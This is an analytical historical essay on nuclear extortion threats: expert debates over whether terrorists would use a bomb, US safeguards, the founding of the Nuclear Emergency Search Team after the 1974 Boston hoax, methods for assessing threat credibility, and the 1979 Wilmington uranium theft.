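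A group with more than one device could make a more believable threat, but a settlement would be harder to reach. Jenkins thought it possible, though less likely than a warning with demands, that terrorists would set off one bomb first to make the threat of a second believable. The government would then have little doubt that they could build one. But it could not be sure that a group which surrendered one device had no others, so conceding would offer even less protection.

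Jenkins still thought that a credible nuclear threat might require governments to negotiate and make limited concessions, if only to delay an attack while they gathered information. He pointed out that governments had adopted their policies of no negotiation or no concessions for cases in which terrorists could kill only a limited number of hostages. Under a nuclear threat, they might have to stop treating every gain for the terrorists as an equal loss for themselves. He also noticed that when hostages died after a government refused to negotiate, the public often blamed the government as much as the terrorists.

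This is a good argument for talking, but a weaker one for making concessions. Talking does little harm and gives searchers time. A publicized concession would do more harm, because Jenkins expected a first real incident to prompt a wave of threats from disturbed people and bluffing groups, at a time when officials would be reluctant to call a bluff.

### Schelling's comparison with states

Thomas Schelling, an economist who had done much to develop the theory of threats and bargaining, argued in 1982 that terrorists might use a nuclear bomb for influence, much as states do. He repeated the argument in a 2005 newspaper article, which Marginal Revolution's *Terrorists with nuclear weapons* (2005) quotes.

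In a 1984 passage that appears in *Schelling on Who Will Have the Bomb?*, Schelling wrote that an organisation with the brains, money, teamwork and discipline to build a nuclear bomb would have plenty of time to think about how to use it. After weeks of arguing, its members would discover that the bomb was most effective as a means of influence. They could prove that they had it without detonating it, which would give them "something of the status of a nation". They might then threaten military targets, keep the bomb intact if the threat worked, and get more satisfaction from holding off a great power than from killing large numbers of people.

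Schelling based his argument on how governments had behaved. In a 2007 article about Iran in the MIT International Review, he observed that for 60 years states had used nuclear weapons for influence, not on battlefields or populations, and he called warheads too precious to "waste" on killing people.

Schelling and Jenkins were partly discussing different demands. Jenkins was thinking mostly of demands that governments do something, such as release prisoners or change a policy. Schelling's example is a threat that keeps a powerful country from doing something. Enforcement is less of a problem there, because the group never offers to give up the bomb and the other side complies by staying away for as long as the threat lasts. Jenkins accepted something similar for the Palestinians, who already had political institutions, a constituency and international recognition. A bomb might give them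 what he called "psychological insurance against extinction". He thought most other groups would get little from possession alone.

But a hidden group would find it much harder than a state to deter anyone for long. A nuclear state usually has several weapons, territory on which to guard them, and a reasonable chance that some would survive an attack. A group with one bomb loses all its leverage if the bomb is found, so its enemies have a strong reason to keep looking. American intelligence analysts used similar reasoning in 1968 when they doubted that China would hide a bomb in the United States.

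Schelling's argument also depends heavily on terrorists being able to prove they have a bomb. A government will not hold back for long if it does not believe in the bomb, but any evidence that convinces it may also help investigators find the group. Schelling was confident that terrorists could provide this proof but less confident about what would follow. In the 1984 passage, he described the threat as possibly "as diplomatically unwieldy as it is enormous", which is fairly close to Jenkins's view.

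As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has had a nuclear weapon, so neither argument has faced a direct test. Schelling's forecast that a group would acquire one did fail. In a retrospective quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, he recalled hedging about the 1980s but sounding firm about the 1990s, and said that none of his knowledgeable colleagues had found the forecast outlandish. "Something needs to be explained!" he wrote, and went through the many steps a group would have to complete. The blog's writer was more interested in why none of those experts had drawn up the same list in 1982.

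The failed forecast does not refute Schelling's view of what terrorists would do if they got a bomb. The evidence from al-Qaeda, the group most often suspected of wanting one, is mixed. Osama bin Laden's claim to hold nuclear weapons as a deterrent resembles Schelling's argument. But Jenkins said in a 2008 interview with Kitfield, *Expert says nuclear terrorism is not a major threat*, that he suspected bin Laden would use a nuclear weapon if he could get one.

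### What changed in safeguards

The warnings about theft had practical effects fairly quickly. The GAO, which audits for Congress, had already called for better protection in *Improvements Needed in the Program for the Protection of Special Nuclear Material*. In 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulating civilian nuclear plants from the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress wanted to know whether the NRC also needed a federal security agency. The NRC's *Security Agency Study* (1976) addressed that question, but private companies continued to guard their own plants. Memorandum 254 also had a continuing effect, since a record the NRC (2024) released refers to an annual safeguards report for the National Security Council.

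In January 1976 the NRC began a special review of 15 facilities that held significant amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspectors assessed whether each could withstand one dishonest employee in any position, or three well-armed and well-trained outsiders who might have inside help. Regulators had not previously defined what a plant had to withstand, so it was hard to judge whether its security was good enough. Three attackers was still a modest number, since eight had attacked the Israeli team at the 1972 Munich Olympics.

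The largest change was that the United States never built the plutonium industry Willrich and Taylor had warned about, which would have shipped large quantities of separated plutonium around the country. In April 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely, mainly because he feared that more countries would use civilian plutonium to make weapons. American power companies went on storing their spent fuel with the plutonium still inside it, which Willrich and Taylor had considered the safest arrangement. It is therefore difficult to say whether they exaggerated the danger.

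The NRC's *Domestic Safeguards* describes the current programme of guards, barriers, material accounting and regular threat assessments, but some protections are now in dispute. The Steady State's *Plutonium Giveaway Another Rash Step* criticises an executive order by President Trump that reversed a plan to dilute and bury surplus weapons plutonium. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* objects to a proposed rule that would let reactor owners dismiss their armed response forces and rely on local police. Both are advocacy pieces that argue strongly against the changes. The issues, much as in 1974, are how much plutonium should leave secure storage and who should be ready to fight an armed attack on a reactor.

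### How Jenkins and his critics judged the matter later

Jenkins did not become much more alarmed with time, even after September 2001. In *Nuclear Terror* (2007), he wrote that it was still speculation whether nuclear terrorism could be avoided or was only a matter of time. In the 2008 interview, he distinguished nuclear terrorism, which had not happened, from nuclear terror, the fear of it, which had a long history. He said al-Qaeda had become the first non-state nuclear power without having any nuclear weapons, because it could frighten people just by talking about them.

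Jenkins told Kitfield that the experts of the 1970s bore some responsibility for giving terrorists the idea. Weapons designers had shown that an outsider might build a bomb and then suggested terrorists as the likely builders, before any terrorist had thought of it. "To a certain extent, we educated the terrorists on the subject," he said. That may be unfair to Taylor, whose warnings also helped improve security. Jenkins wanted governments to secure nuclear material and to hold fully responsible any country that helped terrorists get a bomb.

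Other experts thought the danger had grown. Bunn (2009), in *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*, cites President Obama's warning that the possibility of terrorists getting a bomb was the most immediate and extreme threat to global security. Obama promised an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. The Harvard report *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (2016) likewise described the threat as real and urgent. Litwak, in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, points to Pakistan's fast-growing arsenal, the possibility of a North Korean sale, and Russia's withdrawal from a 20-year programme of cooperation with the United States on reducing nuclear dangers. These are reasons to worry that a group could obtain a bomb, but they offer little evidence about whether it could extort anything with one.

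The clearest disagreement came in *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (2016), a pair of papers by Jenkins and John Lauder, a former director of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center. Jenkins argued that the threat was overblown, and that officials should treat it as a smaller part of the danger from states acquiring and using nuclear weapons. If governments stopped the spread of these weapons and protected existing stocks, he said, they would largely deal with the terrorist threat as well. Lauder thought the threat was growing and that governments should prepare for it specifically and immediately. Henry Sokolski, who introduced the papers, declined to call either man wrong and said the difficulty was deciding which view to emphasise.

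They could agree on guarding nuclear material, so their dispute was largely about how much more to do. I find Jenkins more persuasive on the likelihood of a terrorist bomb, since there had been none in forty years of warnings. But guarding material does not stop hoaxes, which Jenkins had always considered the most likely kind of nuclear incident. Officials who receive a threat still need a way to tell whether it is real.

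## The Boston threat of 1974 and the founding of the search team

In May 1974 the FBI received a letter saying that a nuclear bomb would go off somewhere in Boston unless someone left $200,000 at a particular place. The government already knew about nuclear hoaxes. Larson's slides, *Don't Mess with the NEST* (2012), list one a year from 1971 to 1973, after the Orlando case. But the Federation of American Scientists' review of Richelson's book on NEST quotes his description of the Boston letter as the government's "first serious nuclear threat".

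The FBI asked for technical help. William Chambers, a physicist at Los Alamos, got orders to assemble a team to search Boston for the bomb. Experts came from Los Alamos, the Livermore laboratory in California and EG&G, a contractor to the weapons programme. An official from the Atomic Energy Commission's headquarters directed them.

According to the National Security Archive's *Mighty Derringer* (2012), the search team flew to Griffiss Air Force Base in Rome, New York, more than 200 miles west of Boston. Meanwhile someone, presumably the FBI, left $200,000 in fake bills at the place named in the letter. Nobody came for the money, and the crisis faded before the team could go on to Boston. Neither the Archive nor Larson names a culprit.

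The journey had gone badly even before that. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) calls it a debacle in which the scientists and their equipment arrived at different airports. The team hurriedly rented vans for its radiation detectors, then found it had no power drills to install them. The Los Angeles Times (1997) similarly reports that luggage and vital equipment ended up in one city and the people in another.

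The Los Angeles Times' 1986 article *Secret Unit* includes Boston among the cities that NEST had searched. That is probably wrong, because NEST did not exist at the time of the threat, and the Archive bases its more detailed account on Richelson's book. The story about the drills could still be true, because the team might have rented the vans near the air base.

The team's problem was logistics. The laboratories had bomb experts and radiation detectors, but nobody whose job was to get the people, instruments and tools to the same place at the same time. If the bomb had been real, the country's best-qualified searchers would have been in another state when the deadline passed.

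### What existed before Boston

Most of the available equipment came from preparations for accidents. In January 1966 an American B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a refuelling aircraft near Palomares, Spain, and scattered plutonium over more than 500 acres. Duane Sewell, then deputy director at Livermore, sent a staff member, who concluded that officials needed to prepare better for the next crash. According to Sewell's account in HeraldNet's *Problems hamper officials' search for 'dirty bombs'*, the laboratory then developed detectors for the gamma rays (a penetrating form of radiation) that a lost weapon gives off, and "laboratories on wheels" that aircraft could carry to an accident. When another B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, a Livermore team worked there.

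This experience was useful, but looking for a crashed weapon is easier in several ways than looking for a hidden one. After a crash, the military knows that a weapon is missing, what type it is and roughly where the aircraft came down, whereas the searchers in Boston did not know whether there was anything to find. A crash also involves no extortionist setting a deadline, and the searchers have less reason to hide what they are doing.

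Fred Jessen began work on this different problem at Livermore in April 1974, only a month before the Boston letter, when he set up a programme called Warmspot. The hoaxes that prompted his work included a threat to destroy Chicago, which Gizmodo dates to March 1973. Livermore built a search van for the programme with radiation detectors that people could also carry by hand.

Chambers's team needed a van like this in May and did not have one. Larson does not say when Livermore finished it, and the programme was then only a month old, so it may well have had nothing ready to send. Even a finished van would have been on the other side of the country. Warmspot was also one laboratory's project, so Jessen presumably had no authority over staff at Los Alamos or EG&G. Larson says it was clear after Boston that the response needed a formal federal organisation.

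### What General Graves ordered

Six months later, on 18 November 1974, Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the military side of the Atomic Energy Commission, sent an order to Mahlon Gates, the manager of its Nevada Operations Office. His two-page memorandum, *Responsibility for Search and Detection Operations* (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974), put Gates in charge of all the commission's field operations that used radiation detectors to look for lost or stolen nuclear weapons and special nuclear material. It also covered threats to explode a nuclear bomb or spread radioactive material.

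The Nevada office was a sensible choice because it managed the site where the United States tested its nuclear weapons, so it was used to bringing scientists and instruments from several laboratories to a remote place and making them work together. A message from headquarters in January 1973 had also already made Gates responsible for deploying SANDS. The memorandum does not explain the name, but the context suggests a set of detection equipment.

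Graves gave Gates six duties, several of which closely matched the problems in May. Gates had to keep plans ready for a deployment that would draw on Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the third weapons laboratory. He had to provide transport, supplies and communications, and keep an up-to-date catalogue of detectors and "ancillary equipment", presumably including drills. He also had to arrange in advance for scientific advisers and technicians to be available.

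Gates's other two duties were to be ready to take command of all the commission's staff and contractors at the scene, and to support the senior FBI agent or whichever official was in overall charge.

Before Gates could send a team, Graves or the head of the commission's operations centre had to approve each use of the detectors. Nevada paid for planning and preparation out of its annual budget, while headquarters decided how to fund each emergency deployment. This probably made it easier to respond to a doubtful threat, since a false alarm would not use up the money for the next year's preparations.

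The memorandum contained much less about what to do once the team had found a bomb. Military bomb-disposal specialists would disarm it, headquarters could send scientists to help them, and Gates would provide those scientists with supplies and communications. Graves seems to have been thinking mainly about the search, which is understandable after an incident in which the searchers had not arrived.

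The memorandum gave an existing office a job, and the office set up NEST to do it. Richelson therefore treats the memorandum as NEST's founding document, but when NEST began is open to argument because the memorandum doesn't mention NEST or order anyone to create a new team.

### Disagreements about the president, the date and the name

The published accounts contradict one another on several basic points, probably in part because of secrecy. Department of Energy guidance exempts pre-1976 NEST documents from automatic declassification, so writers have had to rely heavily on memories and the few papers the government has released.

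Several accounts credit President Ford with creating NEST. The Bulletin says he was appalled by the failures in Boston and initiated the team's creation. The 1986 newspaper article says he created it by executive order. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs NEST today, says in a brochure for the team's fiftieth anniversary that an increase in extortion cases prompted Ford to establish NEST and "add it to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954".

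Richelson and Larson both date the threat to May 1974, when Nixon was still president. Ford took office on 9 August. Some popular accounts move the letter to late 1974, which places it in Ford's presidency, but the May date has better support and fits with a Livermore programme that was only just starting.

Ford could still have reacted to the failure after he became president, and he was in office when Graves wrote to Gates. According to the 1997 article, he ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to devise a plan, which is plausible. The evidence for anything more formal is weak. Graves cites the message of January 1973 as background but no presidential order, and a president cannot add a team to an act of Congress. The White House had also taken an interest before Ford took office, as Nixon's April 1974 directive on protecting nuclear material shows. The safest conclusion is that the commission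 created the team while Ford was president, perhaps at his urging.

The disagreement about the founding date is easier to settle. Richelson dates it from the Graves memorandum of November 1974, whereas Reed and Time's *Nuclear Ninjas* say 1975. Larson's slides may explain both dates. He says that Warmspot became part of NEST, a team shared by several organisations, in November 1975, so NEST must already have existed in some form. Gates therefore received the job in November 1974, and the team took shape over the following year. It was working by late 1975, when it searched Union Oil's properties in Los Angeles.

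Two accounts also name the wrong agency for the dates they give. Reed puts the merger of November 1975 under the Atomic Energy Commission, which no longer existed. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Meeting Minutes* (1975) record Gates telling state legislators that March that the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) had replaced the commission. *Using Stylistic Analysis to Assess Threat Messages* (1985), a report on extortion letters, says that ERDA established NEST in 1974, but ERDA did not begin work until January 1975.

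Finally, the sources disagree about when the Nuclear Emergency Search Team became the Nuclear Emergency Support Team. Reed and Larson both describe the change as part of a reorganisation that followed a large exercise in New Orleans in 1994. Richelson's (2009) history of the team's later years dates the new name to 2002, as does the NNSA. Reed and Larson seem to have treated the reorganisation and the renaming as one event. By the late 1990s NEST had become a general term for several specialised teams, but the S still stood for "Search" until 2002, when "Support" replaced it to emphasise that the team assists the FBI at home and the State Department abroad.

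### Volunteers who kept their ordinary jobs

NEST had very few full-time members. Almost all were volunteers with regular jobs at Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia or a contractor such as EG&G. They designed weapons, worked on diagnostics, protected staff from radiation or ran computers, and joined NEST only for an exercise or an emergency. Some also helped to design its detectors. The laboratories organised them into teams for jobs such as searching for a device, working out how it was built, disabling it and containing the debris. The teams trained together, stored their equipment in advance and took turns being on call at all hours.

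This arrangement made sense because the people most likely to understand an unfamiliar bomb were those who worked on bombs every day, and they would have lost some of that skill if they had spent years waiting for a call. It was also cheap. NEST's budget was about $1.5 million in the mid-1970s and $8.7 million by 1986, and most of the money went to equipment.

The disadvantage was that the volunteers lived mainly in California, New Mexico and Nevada, so a threat to an eastern city would again mean flying people and equipment across the country from several places. ERDA's *Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST)*, a fact sheet from 1977, says that parts of the team could mobilise within two hours and then travel by military, commercial or government aircraft. The 1986 newspaper article restates this as an ability to deploy within two hours to a target anywhere in the world, which can only mean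 that the team would be ready to leave in that time.

A real emergency in January 1978 gives a better idea of how long NEST takes to respond. NEST knew that a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor was about to fall to earth, so it loaded its equipment onto aircraft and put its people on two-hour alert. The satellite came down in northern Canada, and NEST was flying its first search pattern 22 hours after the Canadian government asked for help. That was quick for such a remote area, but an extortionist might not give the government that long, and the team would not usually have its aircraft loaded beforehand.

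### Why the government announced the team in 1977

At first the government did not admit that NEST existed. Even Congress did not learn of it for three years, according to the Bulletin and the 1986 article. Officials had reason to keep quiet, because publicity could have encouraged more hoaxes, and an extortionist who knew how the team searched would have found it easier to hide a device.

But a secret team was hard to use. Police who did not know about NEST could not ask for its help, and they might not understand why strangers were driving slowly around their city in rented vans. A search could also lead to closed roads or an evacuation, which would need the cooperation of the police and the mayor. In 1977 officials concluded that they could no longer deny NEST's existence and that it would have to deal with local authorities.

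They made the announcement quietly, by giving the press ERDA's fact sheet. The sheet is less than two pages long and tells anyone who receives a nuclear threat, or has reason to suspect one, to notify the FBI immediately. The mayor of Orlando had no such instruction in 1970. The sheet also says that federal, state and local agencies must work together to deal with a threat. It reveals little about the team itself, and the scientists' names were still secret nine years later.

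The fact sheet shows how much the job had grown since Graves's memorandum, which mostly covered finding and identifying material. By 1977 NEST was also prepared to estimate whether a device would produce a nuclear explosion or only scatter radioactive material, to predict the injuries and damage, and to help render it safe, meaning disable it. The first task on the list was to evaluate whether the threat was technically credible, which Chambers's team had no established way of doing when it set off for Boston in 1974.

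## How analysts judge whether a threat message is credible

By 1977 NEST had detectors, plans and volunteers on call, but responding to every threatening letter with a search would have exhausted them. That year the Department of Energy and the NRC paid for a project to work out how to decide which letters justified a search. According to the Black Vault, a website that collects released government documents, Livermore directed the work, with specialists from Los Alamos, RAND and the Syracuse Research Corporation. The weapons laboratories could judge whether a device would work, and RAND had studied terrorists for years. The Syracuse company presumably analyzed the language of the letters, since Murray Miron, the psycholinguist who advised NEST, taught at Syracuse University.

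According to Reed, Fred Jessen formed the standing Communicated Threat Credibility Assessment programme in 1978, with a coordinating centre at the Livermore laboratory. Jessen had earlier started the laboratory's Warmspot project.

A message normally reaches the assessors through the FBI. In a 1977 fact sheet, ERDA told anyone who received a nuclear threat to notify the bureau, and in the 1979 case described below, a nuclear plant told the NRC, which told the FBI. The assessors study the text and any drawing or sample that came with it, then advise the officials who decide whether to send a team. If NEST deploys, the assessment also gives it a first idea of what to look for. It may also help the FBI identify the author or negotiate with him.

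According to Reed, the programme always uses two teams to cross-check the conclusions. The check works best if the teams judge the message separately, because a confident physicist who is impressed by a drawing can easily persuade everyone else. Suppose each team wrongly dismisses one real threat in ten and wrongly accepts one hoax in ten. If their mistakes are independent and the government acts whenever either team is worried, it misses only one real threat in 100 but responds to 19 hoaxes in 100. If it waits until both teams are worried, it responds to only one hoax in 100 but misses 19 real threats in 100. Two teams reading the same short letter will tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the real benefit is probably smaller than in this example.

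### Resolve, feasibility and practicality

The assessors apply three tests, which Reed calls behavioural resolve, technical feasibility and operational practicality. Behavioural resolve is the author's willingness to carry out the threat. A letter's tone, its grievance, or careful arrangements for collecting the money may be some evidence of resolve, but a bluffer can write an angry letter too. Actions are better evidence, because someone who has already stolen material or delivered a sample has risked prison.

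A threat is technically feasible if the threatened act would work. Physicists can check whether the material named in the message is suitable, whether there is enough of it, and whether any drawing makes sense. Someone who threatens a nuclear explosion with low-enriched uranium fails this test, although the same person could still scatter the uranium in a street. A bluffer can pass it by copying a competent drawing from a book. A garbled letter does not rule out a real capability, because the group member who wrote it may not be the one who understands the physics.

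Operational practicality is whether this author could get the material, move it, put it in place and avoid arrest long enough to benefit. Much of the evidence comes from outside the message. If a letter claims that the author has plutonium, the obvious step is to ask the places that hold plutonium whether any is missing. Details that only an insider would know also help analysts judge this.

A message can pass one test and fail another. The Orlando boy's drawing persuaded an armament officer in 1970, but the boy had no uranium. The hijackers of Flight 49 had an airliner over Oak Ridge, and the main doubt was whether they were willing to die. A disturbed person may be determined to destroy a city but have no means of doing it.

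A real threat has to pass all three tests, so strength on two of them cannot make up for a serious weakness on the third. If *R* stands for resolve, *T* for feasibility and *O* for practicality, the chance that a threat is real is

P(*R*) × P(*T*, given *R*) × P(*O*, given *R* and *T*).

Suppose the assessors are 90 per cent sure that an author intends to carry out the threat and 80 per cent sure that the design would work, but see only a 1 per cent chance that he has the material. The combined probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01, or about 0.7 per cent. In most cases the answer depends heavily on whether the author could have obtained the material. However, as with the search calculation earlier, even a fraction of one per cent can justify a response if the possible loss is large enough.

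The assessors' greatest difficulty in 1978 was that they had so few real cases to learn from, and other researchers had the same problem. To describe the people who might attack nuclear facilities, DeLeon, Jenkins and colleagues (1978), in *Attributes of Potential Criminal Adversaries of U.S. Nuclear Programs*, had to study other crimes that seemed similar, such as major armed robberies and burglaries. The comparison was sensible for judging practicality, because stealing uranium has much in common with other thefts from guarded places. It is less helpful for judging resolve, because burglars do not usually announce their plans in advance.

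### Miron's threat dictionary

Miron tried to work out an author's background and intentions from the language of the message. He and John Douglas, an agent in the FBI's Behavioral Sciences Unit, described the method in the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin (1979). An operator typed the message into a computer, which looked up each word in a "threat dictionary" that by 1979 held more than 250,000 words in over 350 categories. The program tried to distinguish between different meanings of words with the same spelling. It also counted punctuation, misspellings, types of sentence and, in recordings, the speaker's hesitations. Together, the counts formed a profile of the message.

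Miron had built the dictionary from a wide range of threats, including suicide notes, terrorist communications, hoaxes and threats their authors had carried out. In principle, he could compare a new message with others whose outcome he knew.

Miron also compared each message with ordinary English. The computer held summaries of more than 15 million words of everyday speech and writing, and it flagged any word that the author used unusually often or in an unusual way. Some of these became "signature" words, which Miron expected the same person to use in other messages. If the police had a suspect, he could look for these words in the suspect's known letters.

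Miron therefore used the method to match an anonymous letter to a known writer, guess an unknown writer's background, and predict what the writer would do. The first two uses mainly help the FBI find the writer. Only the third bears directly on whether a threat is credible, and it is by far the hardest to check.

The 1985 report *Using Stylistic Analysis to Assess Threat Messages* came out of the same programme. Michael Morisy's request for its release, on the public records site MuckRock, lists the author as J. E. Peterson of RAND. Stylistic analysis is the study of how someone writes, rather than what they write about. For example, two extortionists may both demand $100,000 for a bomb, but one may constantly write "I" while the other prefers long impersonal sentences.

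Chung and Pennebaker (2011), in *Using Computerized Text Analysis to Assess Threatening Communications and Behavior*, explain why such habits might be informative. English has fewer than 200 common function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, yet they make up over half of everyday speech. People hardly notice these words, so they find them difficult to control, and someone who uses many pronouns in casual talk tends to do so in formal writing too. An extortionist can leave out his home town more easily than he can change how often he writes "the".

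### What the case histories prove

Miron and Douglas supported the method mainly with anecdotes about its successes. In one, someone threatened a flight from New York to Geneva. Miron judged that the author was a German-born man of at least 50 who had come to the United States as an adult and lived there for at least 20 years. He also noticed that the letter ended with nine three-digit numbers, and the first digits of the first three were 6, 2 and 9, the positions of F, B and I in the alphabet. With a further shift of the letters, the rest of the sequence gave "I'm" and a pair of initials. A passenger on the flight matched the profile and part of the initials, and records showed that he had signed similar letters in 1969.

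This is an impressive piece of detection, but much of the success came from the code, which the computer's word counts did not solve. The case is also no evidence of whether Miron could tell a bluff from a real threat.

In another case, a masked man appeared on television claiming to be a Los Angeles policeman who knew of "death squads" in the force. Miron analysed the soundtrack, and the police department later told him that his information had narrowed the search from 7,000 officers to five. About two years after the broadcasts, an officer resigned and admitted that he had made up the story.

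The 1974 kidnapping of the newspaper heiress Patricia Hearst is more relevant to credibility, because Miron made predictions. Soon after her kidnappers, the Symbionese Liberation Army, sent their first tape, he began a series of reports for the FBI. According to the article, he predicted that Hearst would join the group and commit crimes with it, and that its leader and his followers would die in a shoot-out rather than surrender. Hearst did take part in a bank robbery, and the leader and five others died in a gun battle with the police. If Miron wrote these predictions down beforehand as clearly as the article suggests, they were a remarkable success. But the article mentions no wrong predictions and gives no error rate for any of the three jobs, so readers cannot properly judge his successes.

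American courts disagreed on how far to trust the method. In 1977 a federal judge in Colorado refused to let a jury hear Miron identify a man accused of threatening more than 250 companies. The judge accepted that the analysis could help an investigation, but said he would not feel comfortable if a jury convicted someone on it alone. Prosecutors then dropped the case because they had little other evidence. Eight months later, a federal court in Virginia allowed Miron to testify that one person had written four extortion messages, and the jury convicted the defendant on all four counts. The FBI already had matching handwriting on three of the messages and a fingerprint on one, so the verdict is a weak test of the word counts. Both trials concerned who had written the messages, not whether the writer would have carried out the threats.

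Miron and Douglas themselves said that the technique was still developing and had limited use. Their article begins with a case that should have made readers cautious. The notes from the man who kidnapped Charles Lindbergh's baby in 1932 contained German words and spellings, which pointed correctly to a German-born author. But the police caught him only after he spent some of the ransom money and a bank teller recognised one of the bills.

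### Later doubts about reading intent from text

Chung and Pennebaker were sympathetic to computer analysis and had built a word-counting program, but in 2011 they described the study of threatening language as in its infancy. They had met experts who claimed to detect lies or identify authors with more than 90 or 95 per cent accuracy. As far as they knew, no independent laboratory had ever tested any system that relied on human judges. They thought it "inconceivable" that any method, human or computer, could reliably detect real-world deception more than 80 per cent of the time.

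That criticism also applies to judging resolve. Chung and Pennebaker suggest that a bluff should contain some of the language of deception, because its author knows the threat is false. This is reasonable and might help sort a large pile of letters, but an extortionist can lie about one thing and be sincere about another. He might have no nuclear bomb and still fully intend to poison someone, or he might sincerely believe that a device will work when it will not. A sincere author can also lose his nerve before acting.

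Testing such an idea requires many similar threats with known outcomes, which Chung and Pennebaker say researchers seldom have. The shortage is extreme for nuclear threats. There have been so few real ones that a program can learn how nuclear hoaxers write but has almost nothing to compare their messages with.

Many threats are also too short for word counts to mean much. Suppose that a type of word makes up 5 per cent of ordinary English. A 40-word note would contain two such words on average, but about one note in four would contain either none or at least four by chance. An analyst who treated each of those notes as unusual would often find patterns that were not there. A 1,000-word note would contain 50 on average, and one with 100 would be unusual. Checking 350 categories of word makes the problem worse, because some will look unusual in almost any letter.

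The language of a letter can still be useful. A spelling mistake common among German speakers can help detectives, even if it doesn't show whether the writer has plutonium. But officials should probably give much more weight to physical facts they can check, and the assessors had several of these in 1979.

### The Wilmington uranium theft of 1979

On 29 January 1979, the general manager of General Electric's nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, found a letter and a sample of uranium dioxide powder at his office door. The writer said he had taken two five-gallon cans of the powder from the plant, and gave their serial numbers and weight. He demanded $100,000 in cash by 1 February.

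If the company did not pay, the extortionist would first send samples to newspaper editors, senators, leaders of anti-nuclear groups and others. According to the NRC's *IE Investigation Report No. 70-1113/79-04* (1979), if the company still did not pay, he would scatter one can through an unnamed large American city. The second can would go to another city unless he received a further $100,000.

The manager checked the serial numbers and found that both cans were missing. The NRC's regional office in Atlanta learned of this at 11:45, and the FBI took over the investigation the same day. The NRC sent two specialists to the plant on Tuesday to help with material accounting and radiation safety.

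NRC's *IE Circular No. 79-08, Attempted Extortion* (1979) reconstructs the theft from preliminary information. The suspect, a contractor's temporary worker, finished his day shift on Friday and came back that night with the incoming shift. The guard let him in when he showed his Florida driver's licence, which had a blue background like the employees' picture badges. Workmen had removed a gate that would have kept his car away from the building, and a normally locked door stood ajar because its lock had failed. He loaded the cans into his car and left just before midnight, after which he would have had to sign out. The visit took about an hour.

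The NRC's inspectors decided that the plant had not broken any rules, although its security system had failed, according to the circular. The rules required little security for low-enriched uranium and did not require a lock on that door.

Two analyses of the threat survive in the public record. *One Hour Technical and Operational Assessment* (1979), from the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory (LASL), preserves a telex that the laboratory sent to the FBI. This quick assessment covered only two of the three tests, the technical and the operational. LASL judged the threat most probably "real" on both, with moderate confidence in the technical judgement and high confidence in the operational one.

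The reasons in the telex were mostly simple. Nobody could find the two cans, so the author probably had them or knew where they were, and he had supplied a sample. He could send more samples to people such as Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, because he had already sent one. He could also have scattered the powder in many ways, but he had not described any. This omission may explain why Los Alamos was less confident about the technical side. The assessors thought he was probably an employee acting alone for money, partly because $100,000 was a small sum, especially for several people to share, though they acknowledged some signs of accomplices.

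The telex also reproduces a note that came with a vial to the Wilmington Star, the local newspaper. The vial was sealed with tape and marked with a red skull and crossbones. In the note, the extortionist warned the managing editor not to open the vial, said that the uranium inside was radioactive and added "It is death". He told the editor to telephone the plant's manager that day, 30 January. This was two days before the extortionist's own deadline, so he was not following the plan in his first letter. The change was further evidence that he would act, but it also showed that relying on an extortionist's stated timetable is dangerous.

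Miron's analysis went through Livermore. Richelson lists it as a preliminary psycholinguistic report that Jessen sent on 1 February. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Miron worked in parallel with the NEST scientists, and the analyses correctly indicated that the author had no technical training and probably worked at the plant.

The second inference was essentially right, since the suspect worked there for a contractor. It was also fairly easy, because an outsider was unlikely to have the cans, their serial numbers and a way to reach the manager's door. The first is harder to assess. According to the NRC, the suspect normally worked in the plant's chemical laboratory, where he had his own key. As a temporary worker, he may well have had no scientific training, but he had some familiarity with the material. It is unclear whether the first inference helped the FBI choose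 between suspects.

The FBI arrested him on 1 February, the day of the deadline. NZPA-Reuter's *F.B.I. thwarts uranium plot* names him as David Dale, aged 39, and says he was charged with trying to obtain $100,000 from General Electric. According to the Bulletin, he led the authorities to the cans in a nearby field, and they recovered all the uranium. Miron's written report is dated the day of the arrest, so it probably contributed little to it, though Miron may have shared some of his conclusions earlier.

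The author had exaggerated the danger. NRC's *FOIA/PA-2008-0119* (2008), an index of released messages about the case, describes the material as 66 kilograms of uranium enriched to 2.6 per cent, which is useless for a bomb. Breathing in the powder could have harmed people, mostly because uranium is toxic, but scattering it through a city would probably have caused much more fear and cleanup work than illness. The threat was credible in that he had the material and could have spread it. Officials needed to assess both its credibility and the harm it could do before choosing a response.

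President Carter had asked whether the government could deal with the theft of nuclear material. On 28 February the Justice Department (1979) replied that the success at Wilmington indicated that existing procedures for a coordinated response were adequate. One case was weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since the extortionist had made the response easier by using serial numbers that the manager could check, leaving samples as evidence and hiding the cans nearby.

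### The New York drawing of 1975

A threat is much harder to judge when analysts have nothing to check, as with an earlier threat to New York. In 1975, before the credibility programme existed, someone demanded $30 million and claimed to have hidden a nuclear bomb in the city. The letter came with a drawing, and the Bulletin quotes a later description of the drawing as the work of somebody with "more than a passing acquaintance with nuclear physics".

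The threat was fairly plausible technically, but as in Orlando, its author offered only a drawing. The Bulletin's account mentions no sample, missing material or other evidence that he could have made a bomb. The drawing worried investigators enough that the FBI left a fake ransom at the place he had chosen. Nobody collected it, and he did not write again.

The false ransom was an easy way to learn more, since anyone who collected it might have led the police to a device. The author of the threat did not appear, but this did not prove that the threat was a bluff. He might have noticed the police or suspected that the money was false, and a real bomb could still have been in the city. The investigators could become more confident that there was no bomb only as time passed without an explosion.

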